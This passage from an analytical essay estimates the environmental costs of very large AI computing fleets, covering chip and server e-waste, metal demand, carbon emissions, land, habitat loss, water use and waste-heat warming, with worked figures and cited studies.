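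*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reports that waste from chip making doubled between 2016 and 2024. This waste includes hazardous chemicals, wastewater and packaging. The amount grows with the number of silicon wafers factories process, not with the power the finished chips draw. Running more chips at lower speed to save energy could therefore cut heat and carbon but increase chemical pollution.

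### How much electronic waste

*E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, Nature Computational Science, 2024) is the best-known forecast of electronic waste from AI. It projects how much computation generative AI would need, estimates how many servers that would take, and assumes that each server lasts three years. It then adds up the weight of the discarded processors, storage and power supplies. The total for 2020 to 2030 ranges from 1.2 to 5 million tonnes across four growth scenarios. Without any effort to reduce waste, the yearly amount would rise from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to 2.5 million tonnes in 2030, according to the South China Morning Post (2024).

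In 2026 Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam published a much lower estimate of 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes in 2030, which the university compares with all the electronic waste that Denmark, Norway or Austria produces in a year. De Vries-Gao started from the supply of chips rather than the demand for computation. All leading AI chips of recent years have gone through one advanced packaging process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so the capacity of that process limits how many servers anyone can build. Wang and colleagues' projection had no such limit, and their assumption of a three-year server life also contributed to the difference (Resource Recycling, 2026).

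The lower estimate for 2030 is more convincing because the higher one counts discarded servers that the industry couldn't have made. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, an outside expert, had called the 2024 method scientifically valid and its data the best in the public domain, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste*. The method can be sound even though the demand figures used in it were too high. Packaging capacity will grow, so De Vries-Gao's estimate is of little use for later decades.

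*E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reports that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 and that documented recycling covered only 22.3 percent of it. The total could reach 82 million tonnes in 2030, of which AI servers would make up less than 0.3 percent on De Vries-Gao's figures. If AI servers weigh about 10 kilograms per kilowatt and last five years, server waste in the 1 TW case would be about 4 million tonnes a year, or 6 percent of the 2022 total. In the 1,000 TW case it would be 4 billion tonnes a year, about 65 times the 2022 total. Electronic waste contains toxic metals such as lead and chromium, along with gold, silver and palladium, so careless disposal poisons land and wastes metal that miners then have to replace.

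Wang and colleagues estimated that reuse, repair and recycling could reduce the waste by 16 to 86 percent. In their fastest-growing scenario, using each server for one more year avoids 62 percent of the waste, and reusing its parts avoids 42 percent. These savings overlap, so they can't be added together. Part of the saving from the extra year is only a delay, because most servers in a fast-growing fleet are new, and keeping them a year longer moves the disposal of many of them past 2030, when the count ends. *Expert Assessment* reports that many operators retire servers that still work, and that some physically destroy them to protect the data.

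### The attempt to model computing with World3

Adding up materials one at a time can miss effects that reinforce each other, such as pollution that reduces harvests. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on how population and industry might outgrow the Earth's resources, used World3, a computer model built to follow such effects. The model links population, industry, farming, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In its standard run, growth continues until resources become scarce, and industry then collapses.

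In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) added AI to the 2004 version of World3, which already calculated long-lived pollution from industry and farming. They created a third source by assigning a share of industrial output to AI and multiplying it by coefficients for carbon emissions and toxic electronic waste. Both coefficients decline over time as hardware improves. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

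With AI included, long-lived pollution peaked later and 4 percent higher. The difference from the standard run then grew to 22 percent in 2060 and 45 percent in 2100. These later percentages are large partly because pollution in the standard run falls sharply after industry collapses, so the difference is measured against a smaller amount. Humanity's ecological footprint, a measure of how much productive land its consumption and pollution require, ended 11 percent higher.

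The researchers conclude that World3 is a workable tool for studying computing's effects. They call their runs a proof of concept and the numbers illustrative, since any coefficient could be wrong by a factor of ten. That caution is justified, because the runs show that adding a source of pollution raises pollution in the model but provide little evidence of how large the effect would be. They also omit AI's use of metals and land, even though resource depletion causes the collapse in the standard run. The model treats AI's pollution as a share of industrial output, so that pollution shrinks when industry does, and the model can't represent a fleet that keeps expanding toward 1,000 TW.

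The underlying model is controversial too. The economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that it wasn't based on data and gave too little weight to technological progress. Guliyeva and colleagues reply that later researchers found that several of its scenarios were close to what happened. Those comparisons mostly cover the decades of growth, when the scenarios still look alike, so they are weak evidence about whether or when a collapse follows.

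### Where material estimates go wrong

A metal's reserves are only part of what can eventually be mined, so the common method of dividing reserves by yearly use does not show when the metal will run out. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, yet reserves have more than tripled because companies found new deposits and learned to work poorer ones.

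Reserves also cannot grow forever. At today's 20,000 tonnes of copper per gigawatt, the data centres in the 1,000 TW case would need 40 billion tonnes, about 40 times present reserves and several times most estimates of total resources. Ordinary rock contains about 60 grams of copper per tonne, so extracting that much from it would mean digging up the equivalent of a layer more than a metre and a half deep across all the world's land, which would destroy most life on land. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so a fleet wired with it would need thousands of times less rock. Whether the larger fleet's demand for metal would threaten the biosphere therefore depends mostly on what its builders use instead of copper.

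Other estimates count the chips and servers but leave out the power system. In the IEA's 2025 projection, investors spend $4.2 trillion on data centres by 2030 and another $480 billion on the energy supply. The power system makes up a far larger share of the tonnage than of the cost. Solar farms deliver about a fifth of their capacity on average, so supplying 1 TW would take about 5 TW of panels. Using round figures of 3 tonnes of copper, 8 tonnes of aluminium and 60 tonnes of steel per megawatt, the panels and their mounts would need 15 million tonnes of copper, 40 million tonnes of aluminium and 300 million tonnes of steel. The aluminium is more than half of what the world smelts in a year, and these figures leave out batteries and long-distance power lines.

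## Step 5: What the power supply does to carbon, land and water

A chip does the same arithmetic whether its electricity comes from coal or from sunlight, so the harm per calculation depends on the power source as well as the chip. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, one brain equivalent draws 1 kilowatt, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. The table shows roughly what it takes to supply that from different sources:

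| Power source | CO₂ per year | Land | Water consumed by the power source per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 8 tonnes | 1 to 10 m² | 23 m³ |
| Gas | 3.5 tonnes | 0.5 to 5 m² | 7 m³ |
| Nuclear | 0.1 tonnes | 1 to 5 m² | 22 m³ |
| Solar panels | 0.4 tonnes | 25 to 100 m² | 1 m³ |
| Wind | 0.1 tonnes | 300 to 1,000 m², mostly between the turbines | almost none |

The carbon figures for coal and gas include only emissions from burning the fuel. The figures for the other three sources, which burn no fuel, include emissions from building and maintaining the equipment. The water figures for coal, gas and nuclear are for plants cooled by evaporating fresh water.

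At this efficiency the 1 TW case contains a billion brain equivalents, so its totals are a billion times larger. Each tonne becomes a billion tonnes, each square metre becomes a thousand square kilometres, and each cubic metre becomes a cubic kilometre. No source is best in every column. Solar power avoids most of the carbon but needs a lot of land, and nuclear power needs little land but a lot of cooling water.

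### What data centres burn now

In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres' electricity use emits 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. World emissions in 2024 were 41.6 billion tonnes, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), so data centres caused about 0.4 percent. They used about 415 TWh in 2024, which means they emitted about 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Coal supplied about 30 percent of their electricity.

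The agency's November 2026 outlook projects that CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70 percent by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Natural gas would supply around 60 percent of the electricity for data centres in the US, and coal would supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables would supply about 70 percent. Electricity use would double over the same period, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about a sixth.

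In its April report, the IEA projects that renewables will generate 360 TWh for the world's data centres in 2030, gas about 340 TWh, nuclear nearly 120 TWh, and coal about 20 percent of the total. A gas plant emits about 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and a coal plant about 0.95, which works out to about 136 million tonnes from gas and 190 million from coal. So coal would cause more than half of the emissions while supplying a fifth of the power. Replacing the coal would cut emissions more than replacing the gas, although gas attracts more attention because so many companies are planning new gas plants.

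The IEA raised its projection of emissions in 2035 from 300 million tonnes in April 2025 to about 350 million a year later. A 70 percent rise by 2030 would bring emissions to between 310 and 360 million tonnes, depending on whether it starts from 2024 or 2025, which is roughly the level once expected for 2035. In a presentation of its 2025 work, the IEA (2025) also gave a higher figure of 500 million tonnes for 2035, or 1.5 percent of all energy emissions. That would still be a small share, but few other sources of emissions are growing as quickly.

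When technology companies say that they run on renewable power, they mostly mean that they have signed power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy the output of particular wind or solar farms. Data-centre companies' contracts cover almost half of the sector's electricity consumption, according to the IEA. But the contracts usually match total use over a year, so other plants on the grid still have to supply a data centre at night, when solar panels produce nothing. A contract lowers emissions if it pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, but it doesn't change which power plants increase their output when the data centre switches on.

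New gas plants matter beyond 2030 because they can run for thirty years or more. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* reports that the IEA expects US investment in fossil-fuel power plants to overtake China's in 2026. The agency has also lowered its forecast for new US wind and solar power, partly because the Trump administration is phasing out tax credits for renewables. The gas plants planned for US data centres would have nearly as much capacity as all the gas plants in the European Union, according to TRT Haber, a Turkish news channel.

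Many of those plants may never run. In February 2026, the IEA checked satellite images of 50 GW of on-site gas projects and found that construction had not started on three-quarters of the capacity. Any that are built could emit more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than a large gas plant on the grid. The IEA assumes that an on-site turbine turns 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so it emits about 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The best large plants reach nearly 60 percent and emit about 0.35 kilograms.

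### The 1 TW case on gas

Burning gas releases about 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat. A plant that turns half the heat into electricity therefore emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 1 TW fleet uses 8,760 TWh a year, or 8.76 × 10¹² kilowatt-hours:

0.4 kg × 8.76 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10¹² kg, or 3.5 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year

That is about 8 percent of present world emissions. The planet's temperature rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is 0.45 °C for every trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C, so the fleet would add about 0.0016 °C for each year it runs.

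This is too little to notice in any one year, but after 30 years the fleet would have added nearly 0.05 °C, and most of that warming would last for centuries. A coal-powered fleet would add about 0.11 °C over the same period.

The gas figure leaves out leaks. Natural gas is mostly methane, and over a century a kilogram of leaked methane warms the planet about 30 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. If 2 percent of the fleet's gas leaked from wells and pipelines, the warming effect would grow by about a fifth. Supply would also be a problem, because the fleet would need more than 40 percent as much gas as the world burns today.

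A 1,000 TW fleet running on gas would emit carbon dioxide at a rate of 3.5 trillion tonnes a year, slightly more than the atmosphere now contains, but it would use up the world's proven gas reserves in about 40 days. Coal reserves would last a few more months. The carbon risk of a very large fleet therefore comes from its years of growth, while fossil fuels can still power it. Burning all the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release roughly 3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide and warm the planet by well over 1 °C more.

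### What AI might save

AI can also reduce emissions by tuning cement kilns, detecting failing transformers or planning delivery routes more efficiently than people do. The IEA estimates that if the energy sector adopted such tools widely, they could cut emissions by far more than data centres emit.

Known uses of AI could save 3 percent of final energy consumption, or 13 exajoules a year, by 2035. The world emits roughly 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for each exajoule of final energy, so the saving would avoid about 1.1 billion tonnes. That is around three times what the agency expects data centres to emit that year.

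A larger fleet would erase the advantage. Gas plants emitting 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour would cancel the 1.1 billion tonnes of savings if they supplied about 0.3 TW for a year, five or six times the power data centres drew in 2025. A 1 TW fleet running on gas would emit three times the savings, unless the savings grew with the fleet.

There's little reason to expect the emissions savings from AI to grow in proportion to the fleet of AI hardware. Controlling a kiln or forecasting a wind farm's output takes a small model and modest hardware, so most of the savings don't depend on a huge fleet. They also don't offset any particular data centre's emissions, because a company could use AI to run its factory better without anyone building a data centre for video generation.

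The savings may not happen at all. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI. Worries about data protection and cybersecurity also slow adoption, and open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption. Rebound effects could offset part of the savings, for example if self-driving cars draw passengers away from buses and trains. Extra energy demand from AI-driven economic growth could offset all the savings.

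The estimate reasonably describes what today's tools could do if companies used them everywhere. It isn't a forecast, and a government can't count on it to lower emissions the way it can count on closing a coal plant.

### How much land the electricity takes

We can compare the land that power sources need by their power density, which is a plant's average power divided by the area it occupies, in watts per square metre.

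A solar farm's power density, the average power it delivers per square metre of land, depends on the sunlight, the panels and the gaps between them. A sunny desert receives about 250 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Panels that convert a fifth of this produce 50 watts, and dirt, heat and wiring losses reduce that to about 40. This is roughly the maximum for a farm with panels over nearly all of its ground. Most farms leave wide gaps so that the rows don't shade each other when the sun is low and workers can reach them. Their power density is about 10 watts per square metre, and lower in cloudy places.

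| | Densely packed solar (40 W/m²) | Spaced solar (10 W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TW case | 25,000 km² (about the size of Sicily) | 100,000 km² (about the size of Iceland) |
| 1,000 TW case | 25 million km², 17% of all land | 100 million km², 67% of all land |

The smaller fleet would need less than 0.1 percent of the world's land. Its 2 TW of data-centre capacity would add only about 8,000 square kilometres, at around 4 square kilometres of site per gigawatt. The larger fleet would need between about half and twice as much land as all the world's farms and pastures. At the high end, it would have to use forests, tundra and ice sheets, where panels produce much less.

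Wind farms need more space, because turbines too close together slow the wind that reaches each other. They average 1 to 3 watts per square metre, so a 1 TW fleet would need 330,000 to 1 million square kilometres. The foundations and roads occupy only a few percent of that, and farmers can use the rest. Wind can't supply the larger fleet at any spacing, because all the winds on Earth lose only about 1,000 TW to friction.

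Nuclear power is by far the most compact source without direct carbon emissions. A plant, including its share of mines and safety zones, produces roughly 200 to 1,000 watts per square metre. The 1 TW case would take 1,000 to 5,000 square kilometres and about three times the world's current nuclear electricity output. Supplying 1,000 TW would take 1 to 5 million square kilometres, at most about 3 percent of all land. Land limits a solar-powered fleet on Earth much more than a nuclear one. However, a reactor also gives off about two joules of waste heat for every joule of electricity.

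### Habitat loss

Most declining land species are losing their habitat, mainly to farming. Solar farms can do similar harm because builders often clear and level the ground, then fence out larger animals. Roads and power lines split the surrounding land into smaller pieces, where animals find fewer mates and plants spread their seeds less easily. Deserts are habitat too, and their plants and soil crusts can take decades to recover from bulldozing.

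The damage from solar panels depends heavily on where they are built. Panels on roofs, car parks and worn-out farmland destroy hardly any habitat. Sheep can graze between the rows, and some solar farms sow wildflowers that support more insects than the crops they replaced. In the 1 TW case, builders could find enough such sites if governments made them look. Bad siting could still wipe out a rare plant or tortoise species that lives in a single valley.

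Ecologists estimate larger losses from the relation between area and the number of species, S, that the area can support:

S = cAᶻ

A is the area, c depends on the kind of habitat, and z is often about 0.25. If A falls by 17 percent, the number of species falls to 0.83^0.25, or about 95 percent, of its original value. If A falls by 67 percent, about 76 percent of the species remain. On this estimate, the solar farms in the 1,000 TW case would eventually drive 5 to 24 percent of land species to extinction.

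These percentages are rough. The calculation treats all the land under the panels as lost and assumes that the panels replace every kind of habitat in equal proportion. Building only in deserts would affect far fewer species, but the world's hot deserts couldn't hold the larger fleet's solar farms unless the panels stood close together. The formula is also known to overestimate extinctions from the first losses of habitat. But it counts only species that vanish completely, so a bird that loses two-thirds of its range and population still counts as a survivor.

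### What climate models find for desert solar farms

Very large solar farms would also change the weather. Panels are darker than desert sand and turn only part of the light they absorb into electricity, so the surface gets hotter. The hot air rises and draws in moist air from the sea, which brings rain. Plants then grow and bring more rain, because they are darker than sand and release water vapour.

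In *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara increase rain and vegetation* (2018), Li, Kalnay, Motesharrei and colleagues simulated covering the whole desert with solar panels that turned 15 percent of the sunlight into electricity, an average of about 79 TW. Rainfall there rose by about half. With wind turbines added, it more than doubled, and the largest increases came in the Sahel, the dry grassland to the south. More efficient panels would leave less heat in the desert and bring less rain.

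*Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (Lu, Zhang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) found that solar farms that bring more rain to the Sahara could harm other regions. The study used a model in which the oceans could also respond. When panels covered a fifth of the Sahara or more in the model, the tropical rain belt moved north, the Amazon dried out and lost forest, and tropical cyclones became more active. Researchers have reconstructed a similar pattern for about 6,000 years ago, when the Sahara was green, which makes the direction of the changes more believable.

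The sizes of the changes are less certain, because both models represent panels only as a change in how much sunlight the ground reflects, and climate models disagree about tropical rain even without solar farms. Spreading the panels across several continents would make the effects smaller.

A fifth of the Sahara is about 1.8 million square kilometres, or 18 to 70 times the land that the 1 TW case needs. The smaller fleet is therefore unlikely to change rainfall far from the panels. This would become a serious concern at some tens of terawatts if most of the panels stood in one desert. The larger fleet would need between three and eleven times the area of the Sahara. At that size, it would change rainfall around the world, and choosing remote desert sites would not prevent this.

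### Two ways to count water

Withdrawal is the water that a power plant takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that it doesn't return, usually because the water evaporates. Some plants withdraw far more than they consume, because they pump river water past their machinery once and send nearly all of it back, a few degrees warmer. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that published withdrawal figures for power plants range from zero to more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour, while consumption figures stay below 5.

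Withdrawing water and consuming it can both do harm. Large withdrawals trap fish against the intake screens and warm the river downstream, but they leave most of the water for other users. Consumption takes water away from those users, so it matters more in a drought.

Data centres also consume water in two places, at their own site and at the power plants that supply them. In simplified form, Masanet's formula is:

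water = computers' electricity × (site water per kWh + overhead × power-plant water per kWh)

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. If it is 1.2, every kilowatt-hour the computers use requires 1.2 kilowatt-hours from the power plants.

Most of the water used at the site goes into cooling towers. Pumps spray warm water into a stream of air, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators have to drain some of the remaining water and replace it. A dry cooler works like a car radiator and evaporates no water, but it has usually needed more electricity. Some new AI servers could weaken that trade-off because they can use coolant as warm as 45 °C, which dry coolers can supply whenever the outside air is below about 40 °C.

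Data centres with "closed-loop" cooling, which companies often advertise, can still consume water. The water that circulates past the chips may stay in its pipes for years while a cooling tower outside evaporates other water to carry the heat away. Filling the closed pipes takes very little water. For a site with 100 megawatts of computers, Masanet estimates 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for the main cooling loop, which is what three to eight US homes use indoors in a year.

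### How much water data centres consume

In *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity and make their chips. That is roughly 0.03 percent of the fresh water that people consume, most of which goes to irrigation.

Masanet combined published assumptions about US data centres in 2030 and got on-site water consumption of 66 billion to 1.5 trillion litres. Differences in projected electricity use account for a factor of two in that range, and differences in assumed cooling account for the remaining factor of 11. One group of studies assumes mostly air-cooled servers with evaporative cooling, while another assumes a large shift to advanced liquid cooling. Over these few years, the choice of cooling therefore affects on-site water consumption much more than the industry's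 growth rate does.

*The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) reports that AI servers in the United States will consume 200 to 300 billion gallons (about 0.8 to 1.1 trillion litres) of water a year for cooling up to 2030. Xiao and colleagues published almost the same range in Nature Sustainability in 2025, but their range also includes water consumed in generating the electricity, which makes up most of the total. Anyone who treats this total as on-site use will greatly overestimate how much water the data centres draw from local supplies. Masanet finds similarly inconsistent terms in many of the studies he reviewed.

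Hydropower can distort an estimate even more. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity generation. If they count all of it, US hydropower consumes 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. The figure drops to 4.3 if they subtract what the land would have lost without the dam and divide the remainder among electricity, irrigation, flood control and the reservoir's other uses. The second method is fairer to the data centre, since water would keep evaporating from the reservoir if the data centre closed.

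The 1 TW case would consume 2 to 13 cubic kilometres of water a year on site, using the lowest and highest cooling figures in Masanet's review. Power plants would add about 1 cubic kilometre if the fleet ran on solar panels, 7 on gas and 22 on nuclear reactors with cooling towers. The total ranges from about 3 cubic kilometres, for dry-cooled computers on solar power, to about 35 with nuclear power. People consume roughly 2,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, so the highest total would add less than 2 percent. Nuclear plants on the coast could reduce that by cooling with seawater.

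### Where the shortage falls

AI's share of global water use is a poor guide to its effects, because water supplies are mostly local. Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open-source AI. That is about as much as 26,000 average US homes take in for indoor use, though homes return most of their water through the sewers. Council Bluffs lies on the Missouri, one of the largest rivers in North America, but the same demand in a desert town could take a large part of the supply.

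Many US data centres are in dry regions, where land and solar power are cheap. The investment analysts MSCI looked at 14,000 data-centre sites worldwide and found that one in four may face greater water scarcity by 2050. This measures the risk to the data centres more than the harm they do, but their neighbours would face the same shortages.

Evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot afternoons, when gardens, farms and power plants also need it. A water utility has to build its pipes and treatment works for that peak, but studies nearly always report a yearly average. Data centres can reduce their peak demand by filling storage tanks at night or switching to dry cooling. However, dry coolers use the most electricity on those same hot days, and the extra electricity may come from a power plant that evaporates water in a different river basin, shifting the strain to another town's supply.

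Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling the whole fleet this way in the 1,000 TW case would take about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water a year. That is over six times as much fresh water as people now consume, and about a third of what the world's rivers carry to the sea. The fleet would therefore have to release most of its heat directly into the air or the oceans.

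## Step 6: How much the waste heat warms the planet

A data centre can release its heat into the air, a river or the sea, but the heat stays on Earth until the planet radiates it into space. To estimate the warming, we need to know how much heat the computers and their power plants add to what the sun already supplies, and how many degrees the Earth warms for each extra watt per square metre.

### Why the electricity ends as heat

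Machines can turn energy into motion or light, but it usually soon becomes heat. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, trace the energy in coal through a power station. The station releases much of it as heat at once, and the power lines lose a little more. The rest runs motors and lamps. Motors mostly work against friction, which produces heat, and walls and air absorb nearly all the light, which warms them. A lifted weight or a charged battery can store some energy until someone uses it.

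Computers are an especially simple case because they make nothing that stores energy. A disk that holds a trained model contains practically no more energy than a blank one. The current in a chip heats its wires and transistors, and friction soon turns the motion of the air from the fans into heat. Some operators use their warm water to heat nearby homes. That heat eventually leaks outdoors, although it can replace fuel that the residents would have burned.

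The Earth is surrounded by vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiating it away as infrared light. A surface at T kelvin emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so the emission rises steeply with temperature. Extra heat therefore warms the planet until the added radiation balances it. If the heat source stops, the planet gradually cools back to its earlier temperature.

### From Budyko to a balance equation

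The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko pointed out this problem in *Effect of Solar Radiation Variations* (1969), a paper mainly about how the climate responds to changes in sunlight. He noted that all the energy people use turns into heat, and warned that if energy use kept growing at its 1960s rate, this heat would be comparable to the energy from sunlight in less than 200 years.

Budyko also estimated that each 1 percent increase in radiation warms the Earth by 1.1 °C. He compared periods when dust had dimmed the sunlight by different amounts and calculated that total radiation differed by 0.30 percent between them. Since the Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, his estimate equals roughly 0.46 °C per W/m².

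The figure assumes that dust caused the temperature difference, which is a weak assumption. Schrag's *A Faulty Foundation Supports a Powerful Idea* says the central claim of Budyko's article, that volcanic activity caused most past changes in climate, is false. Budyko's general approach has lasted better. He and William Sellers, an American climatologist, renewed interest in energy-balance models, which compare the heat a planet absorbs with the heat it emits. By 1981, there were enough of these models for North to review them at length in *Energy Balance Climate Models*.

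Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model of this kind to ask how long a planet stays habitable if its inhabitants keep using more energy. It treats the whole Earth as one surface with one temperature:

(S ÷ 4)(1 − A) + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴

The left side adds up the heat that reaches the surface, and the right side is the heat the surface emits.

- S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the sun, 1,360 W/m². It is divided by four because the Earth intercepts sunlight as a flat disc would, but a sphere has four times the surface area of that disc.
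- A is the albedo, about 0.3. The first term therefore comes to 238 W/m².
- ε is the share of the surface's infrared light that the atmosphere absorbs. The atmosphere sends half of this back down, which is the greenhouse effect in its simplest form.
- Q is the waste heat, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

With no waste heat and a surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), the surface emits 390 W/m². The equation balances if ε is about 0.78, because the atmosphere then returns 152 W/m², and 238 + 152 = 390.

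Solving for the temperature rise gives

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]

where T₀ is the temperature without waste heat. For Q = 1 W/m² the result is 0.30 °C. The response is almost proportional as long as Q is small compared with 238, so 2 W/m² gives about 0.6 °C.

Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against Flanner's climate simulations for the year 2100. They entered 1.2 W/m², Flanner's waste heat figure for the continental United States and western Europe, and got 0.36 °C of warming. The simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C for those regions. The agreement is good for such a simple formula, but some of it may be luck, because the formula leaves out two effects that act in opposite directions. Wind carries heat out of a region, which lowers the local warming, while feedbacks would raise it.

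### What feedbacks add

The albedo and the atmosphere are fixed in the equation, but both change as the planet warms. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. According to Watkins's *Mikhail I. Budyko's Ice-Albedo Feedback Model*, Budyko's 1969 article was one of the first theoretical studies of this ice-albedo feedback. Clouds also change, probably in ways that add to the warming.

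Feedbacks increase warming by reducing how much extra heat the Earth sheds as it warms. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the planet would send about 3.2 W/m² more into space for each degree of warming if nothing else changed. That implies 0.31 °C of warming per W/m² (1 ÷ 3.2), almost exactly what the simple equation gives. Feedbacks cancel about 2 W/m² of that extra heat loss, leaving only about 1.2 W/m² per degree, so the planet has to warm by more than 0.8 °C to shed one extra W/m².

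The usual estimate for carbon dioxide gives nearly the same figure. Doubling the amount in the air adds about 3.9 W/m² and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C, or 0.77 °C per W/m². The IPCC's likely range for a doubling is 2.5 to 4 °C, so each W/m² probably causes between 0.6 and 1.0 °C of warming, and 0.8 °C is a reasonable round figure.

The estimate draws on observations as well as global climate models. In *An observationally based energy balance for the Earth since 1950*, Murphy, Solomon and colleagues (2009) compared surface temperatures with satellite measurements of radiation and found that the extra energy a warming Earth emits was already significant. Applying a figure derived from carbon dioxide to waste heat assumes that both cause the same warming per watt. The response could differ somewhat, because carbon dioxide acts everywhere at once while machines release their heat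 at the surface and in particular places.

The oceans also delay the warming because they heat up slowly. If the forcing grows over several decades, the planet will have warmed by only about 60 percent of the final amount by the end of that period. Reaching nearly all of it takes centuries of steady heating.

### Today's waste heat

Balbi and Lingam divide the primary energy that people used in 2022 by the Earth's surface area and get 0.04 W/m². They compare this with 2.7 W/m² from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. The heat from all human energy use is therefore about 1.5 percent of the heating from greenhouse gases, and it will eventually warm the planet by about 0.03 °C.

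Data centres' 55 GW, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to 0.0001 W/m², which warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. If heat-driven power plants supplied all the electricity, counting their waste heat too would raise the warming to about three ten-thousandths of a degree. Both amounts are too small to detect in the world's average temperature.

### How much heat each power source adds

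Computers give off the same amount of heat whatever powers them, but the total heat added to the planet depends on the power source. Burning fuel or splitting atoms releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel or the atoms. Solar panels and wind turbines mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

Most nuclear plants and many coal plants boil water to drive a turbine and turn about a third of the heat into electricity. For each watt that reaches the data centre, the plant releases 2 watts of heat on site and the computers release the remaining watt, for a total of 3. The same would be true of a fusion plant that drives a turbine. At 50 percent efficiency the total falls to 2 watts, and no improvement can bring it below 1, because the electricity also becomes heat.

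For a solar panel, what matters is how much more sunlight it absorbs than the ground did before. Suppose a square metre of bright desert receives 250 watts and reflects 30 percent of it, while a panel reflects 10 percent. The sand absorbs 175 watts and the panel absorbs 225, so the panel adds 50 watts of heat to the planet. At 20 percent efficiency, it also produces 50 watts of electricity. Each watt of electricity therefore comes with 1 watt of extra heat, and that includes the heat the computers release when they use it. In general,

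extra heat per watt of electricity = (ground albedo − panel albedo) ÷ efficiency

On dark ground with an albedo of 0.15, a solar panel adds 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity it generates. On fresh snow, which reflects about 80 percent of sunlight, it adds 3.5 watts, more than a nuclear plant adds for the same output.

The heat is released partly at the solar farm and partly at the data centre. On the bright desert, each square metre of panel releases 175 watts as heat, as much as the bare sand did, so all the extra heat comes from the data centre. On the dark ground, each square metre of panel releases 37.5 watts less heat than the land it replaced, while the data centre releases 50 watts.

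Balbi and Lingam use a different version of the formula:

extra heat = power × (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ)

Aₛ is the panel's albedo, and the power is all the sunlight the panel absorbs, as if the panel converted all of it into useful energy. With a perfectly black panel and a planetary albedo of 0.3, each watt of power adds 0.3 watts of heat. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out the panel's limited efficiency. At 20 percent efficiency, the same panel adds 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity, five times as much.

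Using the planet's albedo pushes the result the other way, because clouds account for most of the sunlight the Earth reflects and a panel on the ground doesn't change them. The ground's albedo is the better choice, though it still overstates the effect slightly, because air and clouds absorb or send back down some of the light that bare ground reflects.

Wind turbines add almost no heat, because friction would have turned the energy they take from moving air into heat anyway. Hydroelectric plants likewise use energy that falling water would have released as heat in the riverbed. Balbi and Lingam note that such sources could still affect the climate indirectly, and doubt that they could supply a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing exponentially.

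The table applies these figures to a 1,000 TW fleet. The forcing is the heat per watt times 1,000 TW, divided by the Earth's surface area of 510 trillion square metres.

| Power source for the 1,000 TW case | Heat added per watt of electricity | Forcing | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission or fusion, 33% efficient | 3 W | 5.9 W/m² | 1.8 °C | 4.7 °C |
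| Fission or fusion, 50% efficient | 2 W | 3.9 W/m² | 1.2 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Solar panels on bright desert | 1 W | 2.0 W/m² | 0.6 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Solar panels on dark ground | 0.25 W | 0.5 W/m² | 0.15 °C | 0.4 °C |

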